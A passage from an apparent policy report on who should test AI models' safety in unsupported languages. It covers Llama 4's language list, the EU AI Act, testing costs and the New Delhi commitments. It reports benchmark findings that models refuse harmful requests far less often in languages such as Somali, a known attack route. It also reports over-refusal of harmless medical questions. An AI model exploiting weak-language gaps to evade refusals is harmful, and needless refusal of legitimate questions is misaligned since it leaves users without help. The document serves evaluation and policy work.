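Suppose the health chatbot's deployer builds it on Llama 4, one of Meta's downloadable models. Meta's list of supported languages for Llama 4 includes English and Hindi but not Swahili, and Meta makes anyone who uses the model in Swahili responsible for its safety in that language. EU law requires model developers to pass on some information about limitations, but does not mention languages. The deployer has to test the finished chatbot because nobody else has it. To test it well, the deployer needs test results and materials that only Meta is likely to have.

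### How Meta's list changed

Developers usually publish a model card that describes a model's intended uses and limits. The table shows which languages Meta has put in scope since 2024.

| Model | Release | Text | Questions about images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | April 2024 | English | No image input |
| Llama 3.1 | July 2024 | Eight languages | No image input |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | September 2024 | Eight languages | English |
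| Llama 3.3 | December 2024 | Eight languages | No image input |
| Llama 4 | April 2025 | 12 languages | English, with up to five images |
| Muse Glimmer | August 2026 | No list | No list |

The eight languages are English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai. Llama 4 added Arabic, Indonesian, Tagalog and Vietnamese.

For Llama 3, Meta (2024) declared every language except English out of scope and disclosed that its testing so far had been in English, so the declared limit matched the evidence. Developers could still fine-tune the model (train it further) for other languages if they followed the licence.

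The limit is harder to interpret in later cards. The Llama 3.1 card, in a copy hosted by NVIDIA, lists eight languages and notes that Meta trained the model on more. In the Llama 3.3 card, reproduced in NVIDIA's *llama-3.3-70b-instruct*, Meta warns that the model may write in languages other than those that "meet performance thresholds for safety and helpfulness". Meta strongly discourages developers from offering conversation in these other languages without fine-tuning and extra controls. This suggests that a language had to pass a safety test to get on the list. But the card gives neither the thresholds nor any safety results by language, so a deployer can't tell whether an unlisted language such as Swahili failed or Meta never tested it.

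The Llama 4 card, in NVIDIA's *llama-4-scout-17b-16e-instruct*, declares use in "languages or capabilities beyond those explicitly referenced" out of scope. But Meta's initial training of the model covered 200 languages, and according to *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent summary of public documents, more than 100 of them had at least a billion tokens each. The model can probably hold a conversation in many of the languages that Meta excludes. The card also suggests a system prompt that names the 12 supported languages and then tells the model to reply in whatever language the user speaks, so a deployer who copied it would be telling the model to answer in excluded languages such as Tamil.

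The limit on images is easy to miss. Meta's developer page *Llama 4* states that image understanding is English-only, but NVIDIA's copy of the model card omits this. Someone who read only the card could conclude that the model supports questions in Hindi about a photograph of a medicine packet.

The documents also differ on the number of images. *The Llama 4 Herd* reports that Meta trained the model with up to 48 images per prompt and saw good results with up to eight, but according to the card, Meta tested it with up to five. A safety case should use five as the limit.

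Meta holds developers responsible for safe use in languages beyond those it lists as supported, and tells those who use more than five images to test further. Supported languages need testing too, because Meta asks developers to run safety tests for every application. Meta's own tests combined Llama models with Llama Guard 3, which covers only the original eight languages. The model card's only multilingual score for the finished chat models is for mathematics.

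### Newer and closed models

For its newer downloadable model, Muse Glimmer, Meta no longer publishes a list of supported languages. *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* says the company trained the model on more than 100 languages but has not evaluated it on all of them. It warns that performance may fall outside "the strongly supported set", without naming the languages in that set, and tells developers to run safety tests in their "proposed languages". It does set a clear limit on input channels by stating that audio is unsupported.

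NVIDIA's *muse-glimmer-30b* (2026) lists the deployment geography as "Global" and the testing data as "Undisclosed". It makes users responsible for integrating the model safely. The chatbot's deployer has to treat both Hindi and Swahili as untested with Muse Glimmer, whereas with Llama 4 it at least knows that Meta considers Hindi supported.

Anthropic, whose Claude models customers can use but not download, also has no list of excluded languages, only general guidance that performance varies. It has published more evidence than Meta, including the safety results described earlier, which cover seven languages but not Swahili. Amazon and Microsoft likewise leave customers to test the languages they need.

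When people run a downloaded model such as Llama, its developer cannot see what they send or what the model answers unless someone shares this. If the chatbot gave a dangerous dose in Swahili, Llama's developer, Meta, would find out only from a report. A closed-model provider can look for such failures in its own traffic and correct the model for every customer at once, although the correction may invalidate a customer's earlier tests.

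### A precedent from car parts

Car makers and their suppliers have a method for dividing this kind of work. A microchip supplier often doesn't know which cars will contain its chip, or whether the chip will control the brakes or the windows. ISO 26262, the safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, allows the supplier to develop such a part as a "safety element out of context".

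The supplier first assumes how a car maker will use the part and what safety requirements the part will have to meet. It then designs and tests the part against those requirements, and delivers it with the safety evidence and a list of assumptions of use. For example, a chip supplier might assume that a separate circuit will restart the chip if it freezes.

The integrator, the company that puts the chip into a car, must show that each of the supplier's assumptions holds in that car. If the car lacks a circuit that the supplier assumed, the integrator can add one, ask the supplier to change the chip, or show that the difference doesn't make the car unsafe. It can't use the supplier's evidence as if the circuit existed.

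The next table applies this method to a chatbot built on Llama 4. Some of the assumptions are explicit in Meta's documents and others are implied.

| Assumption | Deployer's check | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| People use one of the 12 listed languages | Compare Meta's list with the chatbot's scope statement | The assumption fails for Swahili, so the deployer needs its own evidence or another model |
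| "Hindi" on Meta's list means the Hindi that users write | Compare Meta's test prompts with users' messages | The card doesn't name a script or describe the prompts, so Hindi in Latin letters needs separate tests |
| The product has safeguards around the model | Test the guard in every declared form of input | Llama Guard's language list includes Hindi but not Swahili |
| The model receives only text or images | Trace what each app sends to the model | Callers' speech reaches the model through a transcriber that Meta hasn't tested |
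| Image questions are in English, with at most five images | Try to send a photograph through every app | None while the chatbot blocks images |
| The deployer runs the model that Meta tested | Record the version and check that the files are unchanged | Fine-tuning for Swahili breaks this assumption, so English and Hindi need new tests |

The last row matters because fine-tuning, which might weaken the model's refusals in English, is the remedy Meta suggests for unlisted languages.

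Model cards lack something that car-chip suppliers have to provide, which is evidence that the part is safe if the assumptions hold. Meta provides the assumptions, but it publishes no safety results for Hindi that a deployer could put in a safety case, so the deployer has little evidence to use even if every assumption holds.

### What EU law requires

In the EU AI Act's terms, Meta is the provider of a general-purpose AI model, and the company that builds the chatbot and offers it under its own name is the provider of an AI system. A clinic that uses the chatbot with its patients is a deployer. The Act would not normally apply to a chatbot offered only in India, Kenya and Tanzania, but the documents it requires from model developers could help deployers anywhere.

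Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires a model's provider to give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations. Annex XII sets the minimum contents of this documentation, which include the modality (such as text or images), format and maximum size of inputs and outputs. Annex XI, which covers the documentation for regulators, also lists modality, but neither annex mentions human languages.

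A provider can therefore complete the entry for modality with the word "text", whether it tested the model in one language or 200. It might still breach the general duty if it knew that the model's refusals failed in Swahili and didn't say so, since that is a limitation. If it had never tested Swahili, it would have no such failure to report, so the duty could give providers a reason not to test.

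As adopted in 2024, the Act exempts free and open-source models from this documentation duty unless they pose a systemic risk. Muse Glimmer would probably be exempt because it has a standard open-source licence. Llama 4 probably wouldn't be, because its licence has conditions that open-source licences don't. For example, according to *The Llama 4 Herd*, companies with more than 700 million monthly users need a separate licence from Meta.

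Article 13 requires high-risk AI systems to come with instructions for use. A system that sorts emergency patients by urgency is high-risk, but a chatbot that gives only general health information may not be. The instructions must cover the system's accuracy and any known circumstances that could create risks. Where appropriate, they must also specify the input data and describe how well the system works for particular groups of people. A list of tested languages would fit under either of the last two items, but the article doesn't explicitly require one.

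**Taking on a provider's duties.** *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026) summarises Article 25 as giving a deployer a provider's duties if it puts its own brand on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or turns another system to a high-risk use. If a clinic adds Swahili to a high-risk system that its provider assessed only in English, the change could count as a substantial modification unless the provider had planned for it. Adding Swahili to a system that isn't high-risk would not make it high-risk.

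Under a July 2026 amendment published on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, the original provider must then give the new provider technical documentation, information about "known limitations and failure modes", and access for testing and validation, among other things. But the original provider owes none of this if it has clearly specified that others must not turn its system into a high-risk one. It can therefore shift the whole burden to the new provider with one sentence in its documentation, much as Meta does for languages with its out-of-scope clause.

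The amended article also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with the suppliers of its components. The agreement must specify the information and technical access the provider needs. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model. The provider could use this agreement to ask for safety results in each language.

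The rules take effect at different times. The dates below come from the amendment and from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

| Rule | Date |
|---|---|
| Article 53, for general-purpose models | In force since 2 August 2025, with enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
| Articles 13 and 25, for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as sorting emergency patients | 2 December 2027 |
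| Articles 13 and 25, for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as some medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Technical standards may eventually provide the details. By October 2026, only one of the planned standards for high-risk systems had appeared, and it covered providers' quality management. The European Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models.

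A 2024 regulation from the US Department of Health and Human Services requires health organisations that receive federal money to have a qualified human translator review machine translations where accuracy is essential. The health organisation is responsible for this review, not the company that made the translation software. An organisation whose chatbot translated its answers into Tamil during a conversation would struggle to comply, because no translator would see an answer before the patient did.

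### The case for each side

The main argument for requiring the deployer to test is that the deployer knows its users and controls the finished product. Meta can't know that the chatbot's users in Mombasa mix English drug names into Swahili, or which painkillers the shops there sell. It also doesn't control the chatbot's system prompt, guard or transcriber, each of which can make an answer safer or more dangerous.

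A strict duty on developers could also backfire. If Meta had to prove that a model was safe in every language it could write, it might train the model to stop answering in small languages, or not release it at all. The present arrangement lets a company in Nairobi improve the model's Swahili without waiting for Meta to do it.

But the developer decides what goes into the model. Meta chose to train Llama 4 on 200 languages and benefits when people use it in languages beyond the 12 it officially supports. The out-of-scope clause lets Meta keep that benefit while leaving the testing to others. The clause also has no effect on attackers, who can download the model and use it in any language without going through a deployer. If the developer doesn't test the model's refusals in Swahili before release, perhaps nobody will.

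The developer is also better able to fix problems. A deployer that finds weak refusals in Swahili can add a guard or fine-tune its own copy, but other companies' chatbots will still have the fault. Meta could correct it for everyone in the next model. If the model is closed, the deployer may not be able to fine-tune it at all.

Who should test these languages depends on the harm. The developer should test for serious misuse, such as help with weapons, in every language in which the model is capable enough to give useful help, whether or not that language is on the supported list. The deployer should test for the mistakes its own product could make, such as wrong doses and missed emergencies. Both should test with ordinary harmful requests, because the model's refusals and the product's guard each need testing.

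This division still leaves the developer with many languages to test. The developer could start by measuring how well the model answers harmless technical questions in each one. A model that can't explain basic chemistry in a language is unlikely to give much help with a chemical weapon in that language. The developer could then focus safety tests on the languages in which the model is competent, and would repeat the check for each new model.

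### What a small deployer can test

For typed Swahili alone, under the looser plan described earlier, the deployer needs 300 clean tests for each of the three most serious harms and 60 for each of the other seven, or 1,320 in total. If a Swahili speaker needs four minutes to write a request and one minute to judge the answer, the tests take 110 hours, or nearly three weeks of full-time work. Health workers would also have to check the medical answers. A small company can manage this for one language, but perhaps not for a dozen. It would also have to judge the answers again whenever the model changed.

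A small deployer can't run some tests, even if it spends all it can afford. It is unlikely to employ anyone who can judge whether an answer would help someone make a biological weapon, and it shouldn't collect such answers to find out. It may also have nobody skilled at inventing new attacks. With a closed model, sending thousands of dangerous requests could look like misuse and get the deployer's account suspended, so it should ask the provider for permission first.

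Leaving the work to deployers also wastes effort. If 500 companies each wrote 1,320 requests in Swahili and judged their own product's answers, they would spend a total of 55,000 hours. If the model's developer paid for the requests once and shared them, writing them would take 88 hours and each company would spend 22 hours judging answers, for a total of about 11,100 hours.

Companies may tune their products to pass the shared requests, so each deployer should add some of its own. The shared requests also can't cover every product's particular dangers. For the most serious kinds of misuse, the developer should keep the requests private and share only the results.

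### What the developer needs to hand over

For this division to work, the chatbot's deployer would need at least the following from the model's developer:

- **The status of each language.** "Tested and passed", "tested and failed" and "never tested" call for different responses. If Swahili failed, the deployer should probably choose another model. If nobody tested it, the deployer can run its own tests and find out.
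- **Results for each language, script and channel.** They should include the number of tests and failures for each type of harm.
- **How the developer made and graded the tests**, including any use of translation or automatic graders.
- **Known failures**, including any that the developer's safeguards catch but the model alone does not. The deployer may be using different safeguards.
- **Notice of changes**, with enough time to repeat the tests before a new version replaces the old one.

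A developer may object that revealing its model's weakest languages would help attackers. It could publish only the status of each language and share the details only with deployers that agree to keep them confidential. Attackers can find weak languages by trying them, but an honest deployer may not discover one until a user gets hurt.

If the developer supplies none of this, the deployer can still declare Swahili, but only based on its own tests. If it can't test for some kinds of misuse itself, it could pay an outside laboratory to do so or block the topic entirely. A health chatbot loses very little by refusing to discuss how to make weapons, as long as the refusal also works in Swahili.

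## What does a narrow scope cost the people it leaves out?

A narrow scope stops a deployer from claiming more than its evidence supports, but some of the people it leaves out get no answer, and others get answers without the safeguards that English speakers have. In India alone, Meta's list of 12 languages for Llama 4 leaves out between 390 and 520 million people, based on the last census.

### How many people does a list leave out?

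Of those 12 languages, only Hindi and English have many speakers in India. The country's latest census, in 2011, recorded each person's mother tongue and up to two other languages.

| Language | First language | Second or third language | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 530 million | 160 million | 690 million |
| English | 0.3 million | 130 million | 130 million |

India then had 1,210 million people, of whom 690 million reported speaking Hindi and 520 million did not. Meta's list would leave out all 520 million if every English speaker also spoke Hindi, and 390 million if none of the 130 million English speakers did. The true figure is therefore between 32% and 43% of the population.

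The census count of 530 million Hindi speakers has weaknesses besides its age. People reported their own languages, and someone who can bargain in Hindi may not be able to follow instructions for insulin. About a quarter of people aged seven and over could not read or write, so a typed chatbot excludes many who speak a listed language. The count also includes about 200 million people who named Bhojpuri, Rajasthani or another mother tongue that the census groups under Hindi.

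Worldwide estimates depend on which languages count as poorly served. The Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, a joint commitment from September 2026, gives a figure of 3.4 billion speakers of languages under-represented in AI models. *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI* (Kanepajs, Ivanov and Moulange, 2024) gives 1.2 billion for low-resource languages. In its figures for the European Union, English is the first mother tongue of 9.2 million people out of about 422 million, and low-resource languages account for 2.2 million. An English-only language list, like the one Meta published for Llama 3, would therefore leave out 98% of the EU's population by mother tongue, compared with about 0.5% for a list that omitted only the low-resource languages.

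### Answers without safeguards

Few products exclude people entirely because of their language. In 2024, Kanepajs and colleagues knew of no documented case of a developer completely disabling a model's abilities in specific languages. Apple's device-language rule now comes close, since it can switch off Apple Intelligence on a phone set to Catalan. More often, the product still answers in the unlisted language, but its safeguards work less well.

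*SomaliBench Eval* (2026) measured this in four small open models from 2024, using 100 prompts in each language to test refusals.

| Model | Refused in English | Refused in Somali |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 100% | 60% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 96% | 25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 7% |
| Aya-23-8B | 83% | 5% |

These gaps are far too large to be due to chance. But a model that doesn't refuse may produce nonsense instead of dangerous help, so the Somali figures don't measure how often an attacker would succeed. Newer and larger models may also do better.

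*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) found a similar pattern across 23 languages. In low-resource languages, models often answered harmful requests. They also still answered harmless ones, so they had not simply lost the ability to follow instructions. Their internal states still distinguished the two kinds of request. In most languages, a score based on those states ranked a harmful request above a harmless one more than 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The scores were weaker in lower-resource languages, and the signal often did not lead to a refusal. A developer might therefore improve refusals in Somali by making better use of a signal the model already has, which could take less work than teaching it to recognize harmful requests from scratch.

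### Refusals of harmless questions

Recent models rarely refuse ordinary medical questions. *HealMed* (2026) tested four models from OpenAI and Google in nine languages and counted a refusal only when the model declined and gave no useful information. GPT-4o, the oldest of the four, refused 0.44% of questions overall, with rates of 1.5% in Swahili, 2% in Zulu and zero in English and German. If its 3,600 answers were split equally among the languages, Swahili and Zulu accounted for 14 of its 16 refusals. GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% of questions and Gemini 3 Flash refused none.

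Models refuse harmless questions much more often when the questions contain alarming words. *TukaBench* (2026) tested models on harmless prompts in English and six African languages, and the models often refused about half of them. Refusal rates did not differ clearly between English and the African languages, but models more often gave answers that were incoherent or missed the point in the African languages. A deployer that counted only refusals would overlook these failures, which also leave the user without help.

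Evidence from other languages is also mixed. Kanepajs and colleagues sent five models 100 harmless but suspicious-looking prompts in each of the EU's 24 official languages, using machine translation. They found no evidence that models refused these prompts more often in languages with less text online. In Anthropic's tests, however, Claude Opus 4.6 refused harmless requests more often in Hindi than in English.

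Safeguards around the model can add many more wrongful refusals. For example, HaloGuard initially raised false alarms on harmless Chinese sentences. A language gate can also add many when it flags messages wrongly. The chatbot's deployer therefore has to measure wrongful refusals in the finished product, using harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how much paracetamol would harm a child.

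### Second languages and other tools

Someone who can't get an answer in Tamil may try again in English. *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets* (Pollard, 2026) describes a foundation report's warning that if a pregnant woman in Malawi says her water has broken, a model trained on unrepresentative data might translate this as "thrown away water". A woman writing in English as her second language could make the same literal translation herself. A language gate would accept her message because it is in English, and the chatbot might not recognise that she is in labour. Someone asking a legal question could similarly confuse "may" with "must" when describing a court order.

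Other people may turn to a different tool, and the effect on their safety depends on which one they choose. Suppose 1,000 Tamil speakers ask the health chatbot a question and 2% of the answers would be dangerous. If the chatbot answers them all, 20 people receive a dangerous answer. If it turns them all away and 600 ask another chatbot instead, the result depends on the second chatbot:

- If 5% of its answers are dangerous, 30 people receive one.
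- If 1% are dangerous, 6 people do.

The first chatbot's records would show no dangerous answers in either case. The other 400 people receive none, but some of them may have needed urgent help.

Benchmarks such as *HealMed* can't show how often people switch languages or tools, because they test models rather than follow users. A deployer can measure part of this by recording how many people write again in a declared language after seeing the fallback notice and how many leave. It would have to ask the people who left to learn where they went.

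### Does exclusion protect people?

The case for a narrow scope is that people should not have to discover by accident that a health product is unsafe in their language. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj et al., 2026), an essay collection from the research group Carnegie India, warns that a model may answer fluently in an under-represented language while drawing its reasoning from other languages. People who can't check the answer may not notice. A Tamil speaker who knows nobody has tested the chatbot in Tamil can at least treat its advice with suspicion, or call a nurse.

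Critics of narrow scopes can reply that a deployer may improve its safety record by leaving people out. In the earlier example, where one Swahili request in five fails, removing Swahili from the declared scope cuts the reported failure rate from about 1.5% to 0.5%, even if the product keeps giving Swahili speakers the same answers. The deployer also has less reason to pay for Swahili tests, since a bad result could only hurt it.

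Exclusion also affects people unequally, because many speakers of under-represented languages already have less access to doctors, lawyers and other technology. Khlaaf's taxonomy lists language as a protected characteristic for this kind of reason, and Article 21 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination on grounds of language. Kanepajs and colleagues argue that a failure to meet basic safety standards in every language could lead to violations of Article 21. They describe linguistic inclusion as a legal requirement for state institutions, so the argument is stronger for a public hospital's chatbot than for a private company's.

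Defenders of narrow scopes may rightly argue that a safety case should claim a short list of languages rather than a long one without evidence. A company that adds Tamil to its list without testing it gives Tamil speakers false confidence and makes the list less useful to everyone else. But if another company leaves Tamil off its list and its system still answers Tamil prompts, Tamil speakers get the same kind of untested answer. There is also a third option, which is to keep the list short and require the company to investigate what it leaves out.

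The deployer should therefore keep the short list and publish a second list of the languages its users write in but its evidence doesn't cover. For each language, the second list could give the number of messages, what the fallback does and whether anyone has run tests. That would make the exclusion visible without presenting it as a safety result.

### Three ways to lower the cost

**A minimum standard for every language.** The Frontier Model Forum proposes a safety floor for low-resource languages as the lowest of its coverage tiers. For a health chatbot, the floor could require 60 tests without a failure for each of the three most serious harms, which would put an upper limit of about 5% on each failure rate. At five minutes a test, this takes 15 hours per language, or 1,500 hours for 100 languages. One large developer could afford that, though finding testers would be harder than paying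 them. For chemical, biological and nuclear risks, the Forum says evaluators need fluency in the language and technical expertise, and few people have both.

The standard also has to limit refusals of harmless questions. The deployer would need to label these languages separately, because users could mistake a 5% bound for full support. Bringing a language up to the minimum standard may not take much data. Kanepajs and colleagues cite a study in which 900 prompts, half of which required local knowledge, cut the success rate of attacks by more than half.

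A published timetable can set a date for releasing Tamil test results, which the deployer can meet even if the chatbot fails. A fixed date for adding Tamil would put pressure on the deployer to declare it whatever the tests showed. Kanepajs and colleagues recommend that the EU start with reporting, since there is no agreed benchmark on which to base a required score. Developers of the most powerful models would report capabilities in the 24 official languages and resistance to attacks in all natural languages. Kanepajs and colleagues expect standards to tighten later, as they did after the EU required companies to disclose emissions.

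*A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) gives tuberculosis as an example of what translated tests miss. Tuberculosis is common in India and much rarer in the West, so a test translated from English may not include the questions that Indian patients ask. The paper also describes Samiksha, a set of tests whose developers worked with community health workers in India to learn which terms people use and how long they want answers to be.

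Speakers can also find many problems. Singapore's government organised a challenge in which more than 350 people from nine Asian countries got models to produce over 1,000 stereotypes in regional languages. Carnegie India's collection calls for long-term, paid roles for speakers who label and check data, with protection from disturbing material. That protection would matter for safety tests, which require people to read dangerous answers repeatedly.

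Provider funding creates a conflict of interest if the provider also picks the testers. Bhatia and colleagues want evaluators who are independent of providers, legal protection for good-faith researchers, and regular publication of results. Providers could keep evaluators independent by paying into a common fund that someone else manages.

### The New Delhi commitments

On 19 February 2026, leading AI companies signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments at a summit in India. Singh and colleagues count 13 signatories. *The Big Picture* (2026), an analysis by the consultancy The Asia Group, names 11 of them: Amazon, Anthropic, BharatGen, Cohere, Gnani AI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Sarvam AI and Soket.

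The companies voluntarily promised to publish anonymised data on how people use AI and to strengthen tests of their models across languages and cultures, especially under-represented ones. According to The Asia Group, the usage data is due by the next summit, in Geneva in 2027, but the language tests have no such deadline. The Asia Group expects companies to report progress through existing channels, such as the reporting framework of the Hiroshima AI Process.

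A company could keep the second promise without testing safety, although Fortune (2026) described the two as "a pair of safety commitments". According to Singh and colleagues, the second promise is meant to make models more reliable and accessible. Testing whether a model gives good farming advice in Tamil would serve that aim but provide no evidence about how the model handles dangerous requests.

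Much of the signatories' announced work is of this kind. Around the time of the summit, Anthropic announced that it was building tests of agricultural and legal tasks in Indian languages with Karya and the Collective Intelligence Project, and that it planned to make them public. OpenAI had released a test of Indian languages and culture, described in its *Introducing IndQA* (2025), three months before the summit.

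Other projects supply language data. Quartz reported in May 2026 that a partnership between Anthropic and the Gates Foundation would fund open datasets for African languages. Microsoft says a programme it runs with Google's philanthropic arm and other partners has selected 26 projects covering more than 50 African languages, dialects and sign languages. Such data makes later safety tests easier to build, but does not replace them.

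The largest follow-up is the commitment behind the 3.4 billion estimate. According to the Gates Foundation's *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026), 60 organisations signed it in September, aiming to enable these people to use AI in their own language and voice within five years. The signatories include six of the 11 companies above (Amazon, Anthropic, BharatGen, Google, Microsoft and Sarvam) and the OpenAI Foundation, but not Meta or Cohere. The commitment includes benchmarks to track progress, but its section on reaching people "safely" covers privacy, consent and control of data, not dangerous answers. One signatory, the Coalition on Digital Impact (CODI, 2026), went further in its announcement, calling on the developers involved to test their systems in low-resource languages.

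Safety results for individual languages have not clearly become easier to find. Anthropic's September system card gives less detail by language than its system card from the month of the summit. Companies may have run tests that they haven't published.

Pollard reports that an outside secretariat will track what each signatory of the September commitment has promised, although its governance is undecided. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition, has promised to track commitments from all the AI summits, including New Delhi. A useful check on the language promise in Geneva would be whether each company has published refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests in at least one language it had not reported before.
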